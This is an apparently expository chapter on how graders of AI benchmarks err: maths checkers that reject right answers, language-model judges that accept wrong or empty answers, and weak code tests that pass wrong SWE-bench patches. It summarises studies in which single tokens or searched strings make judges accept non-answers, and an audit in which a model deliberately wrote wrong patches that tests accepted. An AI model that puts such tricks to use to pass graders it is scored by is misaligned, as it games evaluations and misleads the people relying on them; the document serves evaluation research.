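On 500 questions from MATH, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The 10.4% the paper reports is therefore a share of all 500 responses, including the wrong ones. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the same base model passed 52% of these questions. If that also held here, the model gave about 312 right answers (260 accepted and 52 rejected), so the checker rejected one in six right answers and the model's solve rate was about 62%.

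Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *TinyV*, where they looked only at rejected answers. They collected four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models then reviewed these rejections, and an answer counted as right only if both marked it right. This gave 87,000 right answers, or 38.5%. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one.

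The paper's abstract applies the 38.5% figure to model responses in general, but it is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false-failure rate, the share of right answers that were rejected, must be much lower. If the checker accepted nearly all of the other 774,000 or so responses, and they were right, it rejected about 87,000 of 861,000 right answers, or 10%. The true rate would be somewhat higher, since some of the other responses presumably had no box. This estimate is close to the results of Huang and Cai and their colleagues.

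Xu and colleagues also sorted the false failures by cause. The most common was a difference in language, where the reference answer or the model's answer contained ordinary words. Formatting came second, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality, came third. The order was different in the rewriting audit, which mostly altered symbols and spacing. Removing stray full stops is worthwhile, but it won't help when the reference answer is "no solution" and the model writes "the equation has no real roots".

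Recall can be far worse when the answers are hard to compare. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on three models' responses to 250 problems that Xu's team had selected as hard to grade. Calling the Math-Verify library directly gave a recall of 38.6%, while the version built into verl, a software package for training models, reached 68.4%. An older checker in verl accepted only 10.1% of the right answers. All three had false-pass rates between 0% and 1.6%. These recall figures don't apply to ordinary questions, but the 30-point gap between the two uses of Math-Verify confirms, on real outputs, that how the library is set up matters a great deal.

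When false passes are negligible, the pass rate is the solve rate multiplied by the recall. A model that solves 80% of the questions passes 69% of them if recall is 86%, and 38% if recall is 47%. The ranking of models would not change if recall were the same for all of them, but Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify had lower recall on the responses of stronger models. They attribute this to harder questions, which only the stronger models can solve and which tend to have complicated answers. Stronger models also reason at greater length, so their writing style may contribute. Either way, the lower recall narrows the measured gap between models. If one model solves 60% of the questions with a recall of 95%, and another solves 75% with a recall of 80%, their pass rates are 57% and 60%, so a lead of 15 points shrinks to 3.

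Repeating the evaluation won't average these errors out, because a checker that can't handle the form of answer a question calls for will probably reject the right answer every time. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight attempts at the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

### Choosing the format and the comparison

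An evaluator can require a fixed format or search for the answer wherever the model puts it. A fixed format makes extraction easy, but the score then partly measures whether the model follows instructions. Searching the whole response penalizes formatting mistakes less, but gives the program more chances to pick out the wrong number. A reasonable compromise is to ask the model to put its final answer in a box, compare only the contents of the box, and count missing boxes separately.

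The requested format also has to suit the checker. In the rewriting audit, Math-Verify's default setting accepted 75.1% of answers inside a box, its plain-expression setting accepted 8.0%, and the string normaliser accepted none. Xin doesn't count these rejections as faults, because some checkers are designed to run after another program has removed the box. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used Math-Verify to parse each reference answer with the setting that suited it and the model's answer with both settings, which avoids the worst mismatches.

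In FrontierMath, the model submits its Python function through a separate tool, so the grader doesn't have to extract an answer from prose. Stray punctuation in the prose can't affect the result, and the model can mention other values while it works. Epoch AI also lists the exact versions of the libraries available to the model, such as SymPy 1.13.3, because a different version might handle the same expression differently. A model that hasn't submitted anything after 660,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that it reads and writes) has to do so in its next message. The limit is 1,000,000 tokens, so the model is less likely to find the answer but run out of room before submitting it.

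The method requires a model that can write code and use tools, and a right answer can still fail if the function exceeds the time limit. It also works only for answers that a program can represent, such as integers, matrices and formulas.

Exact arithmetic is the better way to compare answers when the answer is a whole number or a fraction. The model doesn't have to write the answer in the same form as the key. A program can read 0.028672 as 28672/1000000, reduce it to 448/15625 and accept it with no tolerance. Python's ordinary decimal numbers are rounded approximations, so the program has to convert the text directly into a fraction.

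Exact arithmetic rejects 0.333 for 1/3, so the task statement should either ask for a fraction or specify how many digits are enough. Measurements and results of numerical calculations need a tolerance, which should be wide enough for the rounding that the task statement allows and narrow enough to exclude the nearest plausible mistake. If the tolerance is relative and the reference answer is zero, the margin is also zero, so a tiny rounding error makes a correct answer fail. Adding a small fixed margin solves this.

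Any practical set of rules will fail on some answers, particularly those that contain words. The evaluator can rewrite the questions that produce them to ask for a number, or pass answers the rules reject to a model judge, which accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

### What to test and record

Before running any models, the evaluator should run the checker on the reference answers. Each answer should pass when compared with an identical copy, and again when a full stop, a line break or a box is added. Xin's procedure needs no labels or specialised hardware, so a small version is easy to run. A few answers that are off by one are also worth including, especially where the reference answer is large.

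Published results should name the checker, its version and its extraction setting, as Xin recommends, along with the software it runs on. For the audit, this meant Math-Verify 0.9.0 and its parsing software, ANTLR4 4.13.2, because other versions of ANTLR4 behave differently. The same record should include the tolerance, the time limit and the models' full responses, in case the responses need re-grading.

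The harness should also record crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, rejects 350 and crashes on 50. The pass rate is 60% if crashes count as failures, but a working checker could have given anything from 60% to 65%. Leaving the crashes out gives 600 of 950, or 63%, which assumes that those 50 answers were correct as often as the rest. That assumption may well be wrong, because long and complicated answers are more likely to crash a parser. With only 50 crashes, a person can grade the affected answers by hand.

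## Checking an answer with a language model

Evaluators often use a model judge when a right answer has too many valid forms for any practical set of rules to cover. One solver may give the antiderivative of *x* as *x*²/2 + *C*, and another as (*x*² + *K*)/2. Both are right because *C* and *K* can be any number, but a checker that subtracts one expression from the other gets *C* − *K*/2 instead of zero and rejects the answer. Short answers in ordinary words cause similar problems.

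*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents PrincipiaBench, a benchmark of 2,558 such problems. Every answer is an equation, an inequality, an interval, a set, a matrix or a piecewise function (one that uses different formulas for different ranges of inputs). The researchers found Math-Verify, the rule-based library described in the previous section, surprisingly fragile on these answers, so they graded the benchmark with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

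Turning each question into a multiple-choice one avoids the need for a judge but makes the task easier. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice maths and engineering questions, and scores fell by 10% to 20%. In one example, a model had worked backwards from the options instead of deriving the answer. Part of the fall may instead come from models losing the chance to guess among the options, and from the grader rejecting some right answers.

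### What the judge receives and returns

A judge that compares answers receives the question, the reference answer, the submission and a set of instructions. Two expressions can be equal for one purpose and different for another, so the instructions should specify how much rounding is acceptable, whether the answer needs units and whether the order of a list matters. They should also tell the judge to treat the reference answer as correct. Otherwise, the judge may solve the question itself and grade the submission against its own result.

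The evaluator also has to choose how much of the response to show the judge. The full response helps if the final answer uses symbols defined earlier, but a confident explanation may lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. Showing only the final answer avoids this, though the evaluator then has to extract that answer first, as with rule-based checkers.

The judge usually gives its verdict as a word or number in a fixed place. The records published by Cai and colleagues use 1.0 for a pass and 0.0 for a failure. Many judges write their reasoning first, so the harness has to find the verdict at the end. A judge that reaches its output limit may never give a verdict, and the harness should count these cases separately, as it does with crashes. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report the judge's output limit and the share of invalid responses.

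A general-purpose model such as o3 needs only a suitable prompt to act as a judge. Developers also train smaller models to compare answers, such as CompassVerifier-3B and TIGER-Lab's general-verifier. These cost less to run, and Gupta and Joshi report that the smaller models are more accurate than general models but fail to recognize some valid forms of an answer.

A judge can also work without a reference answer, which is useful when nobody has one. It then has to assess the solution directly, so it needs enough mathematical ability to notice a mistake. Reward models, which developers train to score responses, often work this way. They return a number, and the evaluator picks the threshold for passing.

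### How often judges are wrong

Cai and colleagues report one of the worst results for a model judge. On the 500 MATH questions from the previous section, the judge made 81 false failures and 168 false passes, compared with 52 and none for their rule-based checker. The paper gives the judge's errors as 16.2% and 33.6%, but these are shares of all 500 responses, whereas false-failure and false-pass rates are shares of the right and wrong answers respectively.

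Of the 500 verdicts, 249 were wrong, about as many as tossing a coin would produce. If 312 of the responses were right, as estimated in the previous section, the judge rejected 26% of the right answers and accepted 89% of the wrong ones. It would have given a score of 80% to a model whose solve rate was 62%. The estimate of 312 may be off, but given these counts, the judge accepted right answers at most 4 percentage points more often than wrong ones, however many answers were right.

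It isn't clear which judge this was, because the paper doesn't name it beside the counts. Its description of the experiments names TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues built to recheck answers rejected by a rule-based checker. The description gives the judge's input as the problem and the model's solution, with no mention of a reference answer. But when Cai's team tested TinyV on rejected answers during training, it accepted 93% of the right ones and only 3% of the wrong ones. At that rate, it would have made about 6 false passes on the 500 questions instead of 168. Either the counts come from another judge or the team ran TinyV differently, so they show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to judges in general.

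The same paper has indirect evidence that the choice of judge matters. When the researchers used a judge's verdicts as the only reward in training, all four models had lower average scores than when they used the rule-based checker. They trained only one model with CompassVerifier-3B as the judge, and it scored slightly higher on all six benchmarks than it did with the rule-based checker.

Tao and colleagues also tested model graders on the 250 hard-to-grade problems from the previous section, using the same 750 responses. In the table, general-verifier is the trained comparison model and AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model that works without the reference answer. The reported accuracies imply that about 52% of the responses were right. The last column gives the score each grader would have produced, calculated using this share.

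| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Resulting pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% | 35% |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 29% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 70% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 50% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 41% |

Even on these problems, the best rule-based checker beat the trained comparison model on both counts. The reward model could accept more right answers than the rules did, but only by also accepting many wrong ones. Moving its threshold from 1 to 7 would change the score by 29 points. At a threshold of 5, a quarter of its verdicts are wrong, but the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the pass rate of 50% is close to the true 52%.

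These rates also depend on the test. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that experiment were made by corrupting right ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes models really make. The threshold for accepting an answer may also have been stricter.

Both model graders in the table are small. A stronger model, o3, did much better on the answers in PrincipiaBench. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which o3 and Math-Verify gave different verdicts, and people decided whether each submission matched the reference answer. They agreed with o3 in 158 of the cases (94.05%).

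This test, called Principia VerifyBench, doesn't measure the accuracy of either grader, because it leaves out every case in which the two agreed, and they may have agreed on some wrong verdicts. The test does support trusting a strong judge over Math-Verify when they disagree about a complicated expression. However, o3 is also one of the 27 models that the researchers tested on PrincipiaBench. If o3 misunderstands notation when solving a problem, it may make the same mistake when grading.

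### Submissions with no content

Some judges accept submissions that contain no answer at all, like the empty boxes in the first section. In *One token to fool LLM-as-a-judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens by submitting single symbols and stock phrases in place of solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of these submissions on average and its GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. The open models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B did far worse, accepting 66.8% and 80.6%. The worst combination reached 95.1%, and larger judges weren't reliably safer.

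These four judges all date from 2024. Better models may well have lower rates, but Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, gives no comparable figure for that year's leading commercial models.

In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a newer experiment on open models, Li, Wu and Liu searched a judge's likely outputs for short strings that would make it accept a wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the strings pushed the false-pass rate above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset pairs. That is an upper bound, since few submissions would contain such strings by chance. With more realistic strings, the rate was 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen or Gemma.

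Training can reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on responses they had cut off early and labelled as wrong, which lowered its acceptance of their empty submissions to 0.1%. Li and colleagues also retrained their judges on the strings they had found, but a new search found others that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time. How the judge gives its verdict also matters. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write their verdicts as text were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges that directly output a score resisted them well.

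In an ordinary evaluation, submissions with no answer come mostly from models that give up or reach their length limit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions contain no answer. A judge that accepts 15% of them adds 1.5 points to the score, and one that accepts 80% adds 8 points. The harness can prevent most of this error by failing any submission without a final answer before the judge runs. The evaluator should still give the judge a blank submission for each question and count how many it accepts, which takes only one extra call per question.

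### Shared mistakes and harder questions

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce errors, but the benefit is limited because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 verdicts. If half of each judge's errors instead fall on submissions that mislead all nine, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, so the vote at best halves the error rate of a single judge.

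Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the panel in its title, made up of nine frontier models, carried about as much information as two independent judges, as Gupta and Joshi report. A standard formula shows how much correlation this implies. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Nine judges are worth two votes when *ρ* is about 0.44. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 votes, so most of the cost of a large panel is wasted. A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence than it looks.

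Weighting the votes to allow for shared errors has had mixed results. Zhao, Shin and colleagues' *CARE* (2026) beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but Kohli's attempts closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose members make independent errors. A rule-based checker may be a more useful second opinion than another language model, because its errors have different causes.

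Judges also do worse on difficult material, even when they are given the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of such judges, Yan and colleagues' *VerifyBench* (2026), in which general models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items and the best systems lost about 8. A benchmark of difficult questions therefore needs a judge tested on difficult questions.

The decline is steeper when the judge has no reference answer. In *Variation in Verification* (2026), Zhou and colleagues studied such a judge as the models writing the answers became stronger. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%, according to Gupta and Joshi. A likely reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

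These errors can exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose one model solves 50% of the questions, another solves 70%, and the judge accepts every right answer. If the judge also accepts 32% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger model's, the pass rates are 66% and 95%, a gap of 29 points instead of the true 20. Rule-based checkers tend to understate the difference.

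### Rules first, then a judge, then a person

Despite these problems, a judge can correct the main weakness of rule-based checkers, which is rejecting right answers written in unexpected forms. This should help most with science questions and answers in ordinary words, where the rules fail most often.

A rule-based checker can grade every submission first, and its passes are final. The language model judge then grades only the submissions that the checker rejected. If the judge accepts any of these, a person grades the ones it accepted, or a random sample of them if there are too many.

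For example, 600 of 1,000 answers might be right. The rule-based checker accepts no wrong answers and 86% of the right ones, the average that Huang and colleagues found on maths questions. It therefore passes 516 answers and rejects 84 right ones and 400 wrong ones. Of these rejected answers, the judge accepts 93% of the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones, the rates that Cai and colleagues measured for TinyV. This adds 78 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A person then grades the 90 answers on which the checker and the judge disagree, and removes the 12 wrong ones.

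| Stage | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 516 | 0 | 51.6% |
| Rules and judge | 594 | 12 | 60.6% |
| Rules, judge and person | 594 | 0 | 59.4% |

The true solve rate is 60%, so the rules alone give an estimate 8.4 points too low, and the full procedure gives one 0.6 points too low. The judge runs on fewer than half of the answers, and the person grades only 9% of them. In Cai and colleagues' training runs, TinyV overturned 23% to 27% of the rejections it reviewed, which is similar to the 19% in this example (90 of 484).

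The gain depends on the judge's error rates on answers the rules have rejected. A judge that accepts 89% of wrong answers, as Cai and colleagues' unnamed judge may have done, would pass about 356 of the 400 wrong answers in the example. A person would then have more than 400 disagreements to grade. A judge may be more accurate on an ordinary mixture of answers, because it includes many easy cases that the rules would have settled.

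Each stage can introduce errors that the others miss. If the rules accept a wrong answer, it never reaches the judge or the person. For example, the cascade in Xin's audit accepted every answer of 10,000 or more that was off by one. The first stage should therefore be strict, with exact comparison wherever possible, since the judge can still accept right answers that strict rules reject.

All the false passes the judge adds appear among its disagreements with the rule-based checker. With the empty boxes from the first section, for example, the rules rejected the response and the judge accepted it, so a person checking disagreements would have caught the mistake. But in the treasure question, both graders rejected 0.028672, so the right answer would have failed without anyone looking at it. In the worked example, 6 right answers are lost this way.

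Human graders make mistakes too, particularly if they can see the judge's explanation and find it persuasive, so they should grade each submission using only the question and the reference answer. Including some answers on which the automated graders agreed keeps them from assuming that every case is doubtful. It also gives the evaluator a chance to find wrong answers that the rules accepted and correct answers that both automated graders rejected.

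If there are too many disagreements to grade by hand, a person can grade a random sample to estimate how often the judge was wrong, though this doesn't correct the verdicts that nobody checked. For example, if the judge wrongly accepted 26 answers in a sample of 200 from 9,000 disagreements, then about 13% of the 9,000, or roughly 1,170, are false passes. The evaluator can use that estimate to adjust the overall score.

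Evaluators should publish the judge's name and exact version, the full prompt, and any threshold. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may change or withdraw it, so evaluators should also keep the judge's original outputs. Without them, nobody can tell whether a later change in scores came from the models being tested or from the judge.

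## How tests grade code, and when they pass wrong code

Evaluators grade code by running it, so an unusual way of writing the solution makes no difference. This removes the main weakness of rule-based checkers. But the tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include, so a submission can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs.

### Functions and contest programs

The simplest coding tasks, such as those in the well-known 2021 collections HumanEval and MBPP, require a single function. The test harness calls the function with fixed arguments and compares each result with the known output. Tests for contest programs work in much the same way, but the program reads its input as text, prints its answer and has to finish within a time limit. One failed test normally fails the whole submission.

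Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for centuries that 400 doesn't divide. A model submits this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function checks only whether dividing the year by 4 leaves a remainder of zero. There are three hidden tests:

| Input | Right answer | Function's answer |
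|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | False |
| 2024 | True | True |
| 2000 | True | True |

All three tests pass, although the function ignores the rule about centuries. The author may have included 2000 to test that rule, but 2000 is a leap year with or without it. Adding a test for 1900 exposes the mistake, because the right answer is False and the function returns True.

Passing all four tests doesn't guarantee that the function is correct. A leap-year function that treats 1900 as a special case and otherwise only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 would pass them all but give the wrong answer for 2100.

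### Repairs to real code bases

A repair is harder to test, because a change to one function can affect many others. SWE-bench, the collection of 2,294 tasks from which OpenAI drew SWE-bench Verified, uses tests that the projects' own developers wrote. According to *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built on the same data, SWE-bench's builders looked for accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that resolved a reported issue and changed at least one test file. They kept those with at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test, which fails before the change and passes after it.

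To grade a submission, the harness restores the project's code to its state before the developers' fix. It applies the model's patch, then the developers' changes to the test files, and runs those files. The submission passes only if every FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS test passes.

Few of the tests check for the bug itself. In SWT-Bench's data, a pull request adds 2.9 test cases on average, and about two-thirds of them fail before the repair, so about two tests determine whether the bug is fixed. The developers wrote them to confirm one particular change and had no reason to rule out wrong repairs that nobody had proposed. OpenAI points out that tests written this way can also be too strict.

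*RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to robot software, notes that the human review behind SWE-bench Verified measured only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch. The review therefore didn't address weak tests, which can pass wrong code.

### What stronger tests found

The first large check of this kind was a 2023 project called EvalPlus, which tested single functions and extended HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Models' pass@k scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts passes, fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. EvalPlus also generated about 105 more tests per task for MBPP, which has about three. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small model and found that 15.30% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones.

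In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the passing patches of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's harness runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

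They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers', or the reverse. Of the passing patches, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' in these tests. The researchers inspected 77 of these differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimated from this that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, enough to raise the agents' scores by a little over 6 points.

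One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. A user had reported that SymPy rejected a point's whole-number coordinates as imaginary when automatic evaluation was switched off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error but also made SymPy accept coordinates that really were imaginary. The hidden tests missed this because none of them used such coordinates.

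Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and at least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell by 14.56 points. The five leading agents fared as follows:

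| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.80% | 62.20% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.40% | 65.40% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.80% | 61.20% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.80% | 63.80% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.40% | 61.80% | 5th to 6th |

The original scores of these agents were within 2.4 points of each other, but their losses ranged from 12 to 16.6 points. Weak tests can therefore change which agent ranks first, even though they raise every agent's score.

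One task required Django, a framework for building websites, to give a database password to another program as text. The hidden test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion that a numeric password needs.

Such counts depend heavily on how thoroughly the patches are tested. The tests from UTBoost, an earlier project, reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Yu and colleagues' tests lowered the average score by 16.46 points. But the researchers drew those tasks from ones that at least one agent had passed, which makes a large drop more likely.

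Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined whether a task's tests would accept a wrong patch. A language model wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 11 of the tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. The first version of the study counted 14 tasks (28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi cite as 28.5%), but Rajan removed three after finding that only the reference solution had passed their tests.

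The share rose to 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches. Not all of these patches fail at what the user asked for. If a task counts only when the patch fails on an input that the issue mentions, the shares are 8.2% for the first model and about 22% for the stronger one. The 49 tasks come from just two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Rajan's percentages are the shares of tasks whose tests would accept a wrong patch. An agent trying to fix the bug may never produce such a patch, so readers can't subtract these percentages from a score. The estimates by Wang and Yu and their colleagues are closer to what leaderboard readers need, because they concern patches that agents actually submitted.

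### How to strengthen tests

The cheapest improvement for a repair task is to run all of the project's existing tests, as Wang and colleagues did. Beyond that, evaluators mainly use three methods to find missing tests, and the leap-year function can illustrate all of them. Suppose the reference solution is:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
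        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The first method measures coverage, which is the set of lines that run during the tests. The test for 2000 reaches the first `return`, and the tests for 2023 and 2024 reach the last one. No test reaches `return False`, so the author knows to add a year such as 1900. Measuring coverage on the model's one-line function would not reveal this gap, because any input runs that line.

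The lines to test in a repair are those the developers changed, those that affect the changed lines, and those that depend on them. Yu and colleagues identified these lines within the same function or class and asked a language model for tests that would run any the existing tests had missed. This approach can still miss a fault that shows up in another part of the project. A test can also run a line without checking its result. For example, a test that called the function with 1900 and ignored the answer would give full coverage but wouldn't detect a wrong answer.

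The second method, mutation testing, runs the tests on deliberately wrong variants of the reference solution. If the author deletes the two lines about centuries, the function treats 1900 as a leap year but still passes the three original tests. The author then adds a test that this variant fails.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) applies this idea to another Django task. The reference repair changes both a function that encodes special characters for web pages and a related function that processes web addresses. A variant that changed only the first function passed every original test, because none of those tests ran the second function. The system then gave this variant to a language model to guide it in writing a new test.

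Some variants behave exactly like the reference, and a test that rejected one of those would be too strict. Yu and colleagues therefore took a majority vote of three language-model judgments on whether each variant was equivalent. They used the wrong variants to find missing tests and the equivalent ones to find tests that needed loosening. Generated tests alone caught faulty patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines those tests missed raised this to 198, and adding the variants raised it to 251.

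The third method compares the submission with the reference solution on many random inputs. The author doesn't have to work out any answers, because the reference supplies them. The one-line function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so the chance that *n* random years all miss the mistake is

(1 − 3/400)ⁿ.

With 100 random years, this chance is about 47%, and with 1,000 it is less than 1 in 1,000. Random inputs are less efficient than well-chosen ones at finding rare mistakes, but they can find errors that nobody anticipated.

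The comparison only works if the reference solution is correct and the task allows the inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Testing a repair may also require complicated objects as inputs, which a random generator can't easily produce, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write the tests.

### When the added tests are wrong

Added tests can be wrong, so a lower score may mean only that the tests reject more correct submissions. Rajan had a language model write tests to catch wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. In a separate run, one faulty test required Django's function for encoding special characters to decode them instead.

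Running every new test on the reference solution removes this kind of defect. Yu and colleagues included such a check, so the 61.9% isn't an estimate of the share of bad tests in SWE-ABS. Running each test on the wrong patch it is supposed to catch is also useful. In Rajan's experiments, a model judge endorsed 42 tests that passed on the reference solution and could be run on the wrong patch, but the wrong patch passed 16 of them.

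A test can also be so specific that it accepts the reference solution but rejects other correct ones, for example by demanding the exact wording of an error message. Finding these defects requires running the test on more than one correct solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests by running them on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue. Rajan reports that, in this evaluation, only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

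Zhang's audit of MBPP shows how much bad tests can matter. While training a small model, Zhang collected 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Only 47.57% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The other causes of failure included added tests that rejected correct code, inputs that the task didn't allow, mismatched conventions and time limits. The figure was 68.84% at first and fell as Zhang refined the rules for excusing a program.

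Bad tests seem to be concentrated in a few MBPP tasks. If each task is weighted equally, rather than each program, the share of truly wrong programs rises to 81%. An evaluator may therefore find many of the bad tests quickly by inspecting the tasks with the most new rejections.

Yu and colleagues went further and inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks by hand. They found 53 tasks with tests that required something specific to the reference solution, and corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78%. The paper calls the 53 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how many correct patches the tests rejected.

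Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, which is 15.2% of the original 11,041 patches. They make up about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, even after the corrections. If any tests are still too strict, these tasks are a sensible place to look for them.

The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete repairs. They had no category for correct patches, so their counts don't show how many correct patches the tests rejected.

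If only 47.57% of the rejected patches were wrong, as on MBPP, the share of wrong patches would be about 9% instead of 19.78%, and the leading agent's score would fall to about 71% instead of 62.20%. That assumption is probably too generous to the agents, since Yu and colleagues checked their tests by hand. Wang and colleagues' 11% came from weaker agents and a different method, but it also suggests that the problem is substantial. It is reasonable to conclude that between a tenth and a fifth of the passing patches were wrong, and to treat 62.20% as a low estimate of the agent's true score.

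### Different behaviour and wrong behaviour

Much of the remaining uncertainty is about patches that behave differently from the reference solution but aren't clearly wrong. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on DeepSWE, another benchmark that uses real code bases. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement in the task statement. Two language models reviewed the differences, and both classified the same 47 patches as wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, classified 20 as harmless and was inconclusive on the other 15.

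Rajan confirmed errors in 0.9% of the passing patches. This is a lower bound, and no person reviewed the patches. Rajan reports that TestJack, a system that writes extra tests and keeps those that the reference solution passes, rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two studies used different attempts, but 43.5% is close to the 40% of patches that Rajan found to behave differently. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which differences count as errors.

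Rajan's review of training data found that 169 of 873 patches that had passed their tests differed from the reference on a case the issue described. A language model judged 60 of these patches wrong and 91 harmlessly different, for example in the order or format of their output. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Tests that accepted only the reference's behaviour would have failed all 15.

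### Passing the tests and being merged

A project might not accept a patch even if it fixes the bug. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and decided whether to merge each patch (accept it into the project) or request changes.

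The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, without being told who had written any of the patches. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected these human ones.

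After the adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The tasks on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded half the time were ones that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the patch.

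Maintainers can reject a patch that deserved to pass, so fewer than half of the passes may be false. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. SWE-bench tests only whether a patch resolves the issue without breaking anything, so a working patch in a poor style deserves to pass. Suppose that 60 of 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers reject 30 of those, 10 for not fixing the problem, 5 for breaking other code and 15 for poor quality. If a pass is taken to mean that the patch resolves the issue, the first two groups are 15 false passes and the solve rate is 45%. Counting only patches that a project would merge makes all 30 rejected patches false passes and lowers the rate to 30%.

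Test scores can also show real improvement that merge rates don't. METR found that Claude 4 Opus had almost the same merge rate as the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its unmerged patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality.

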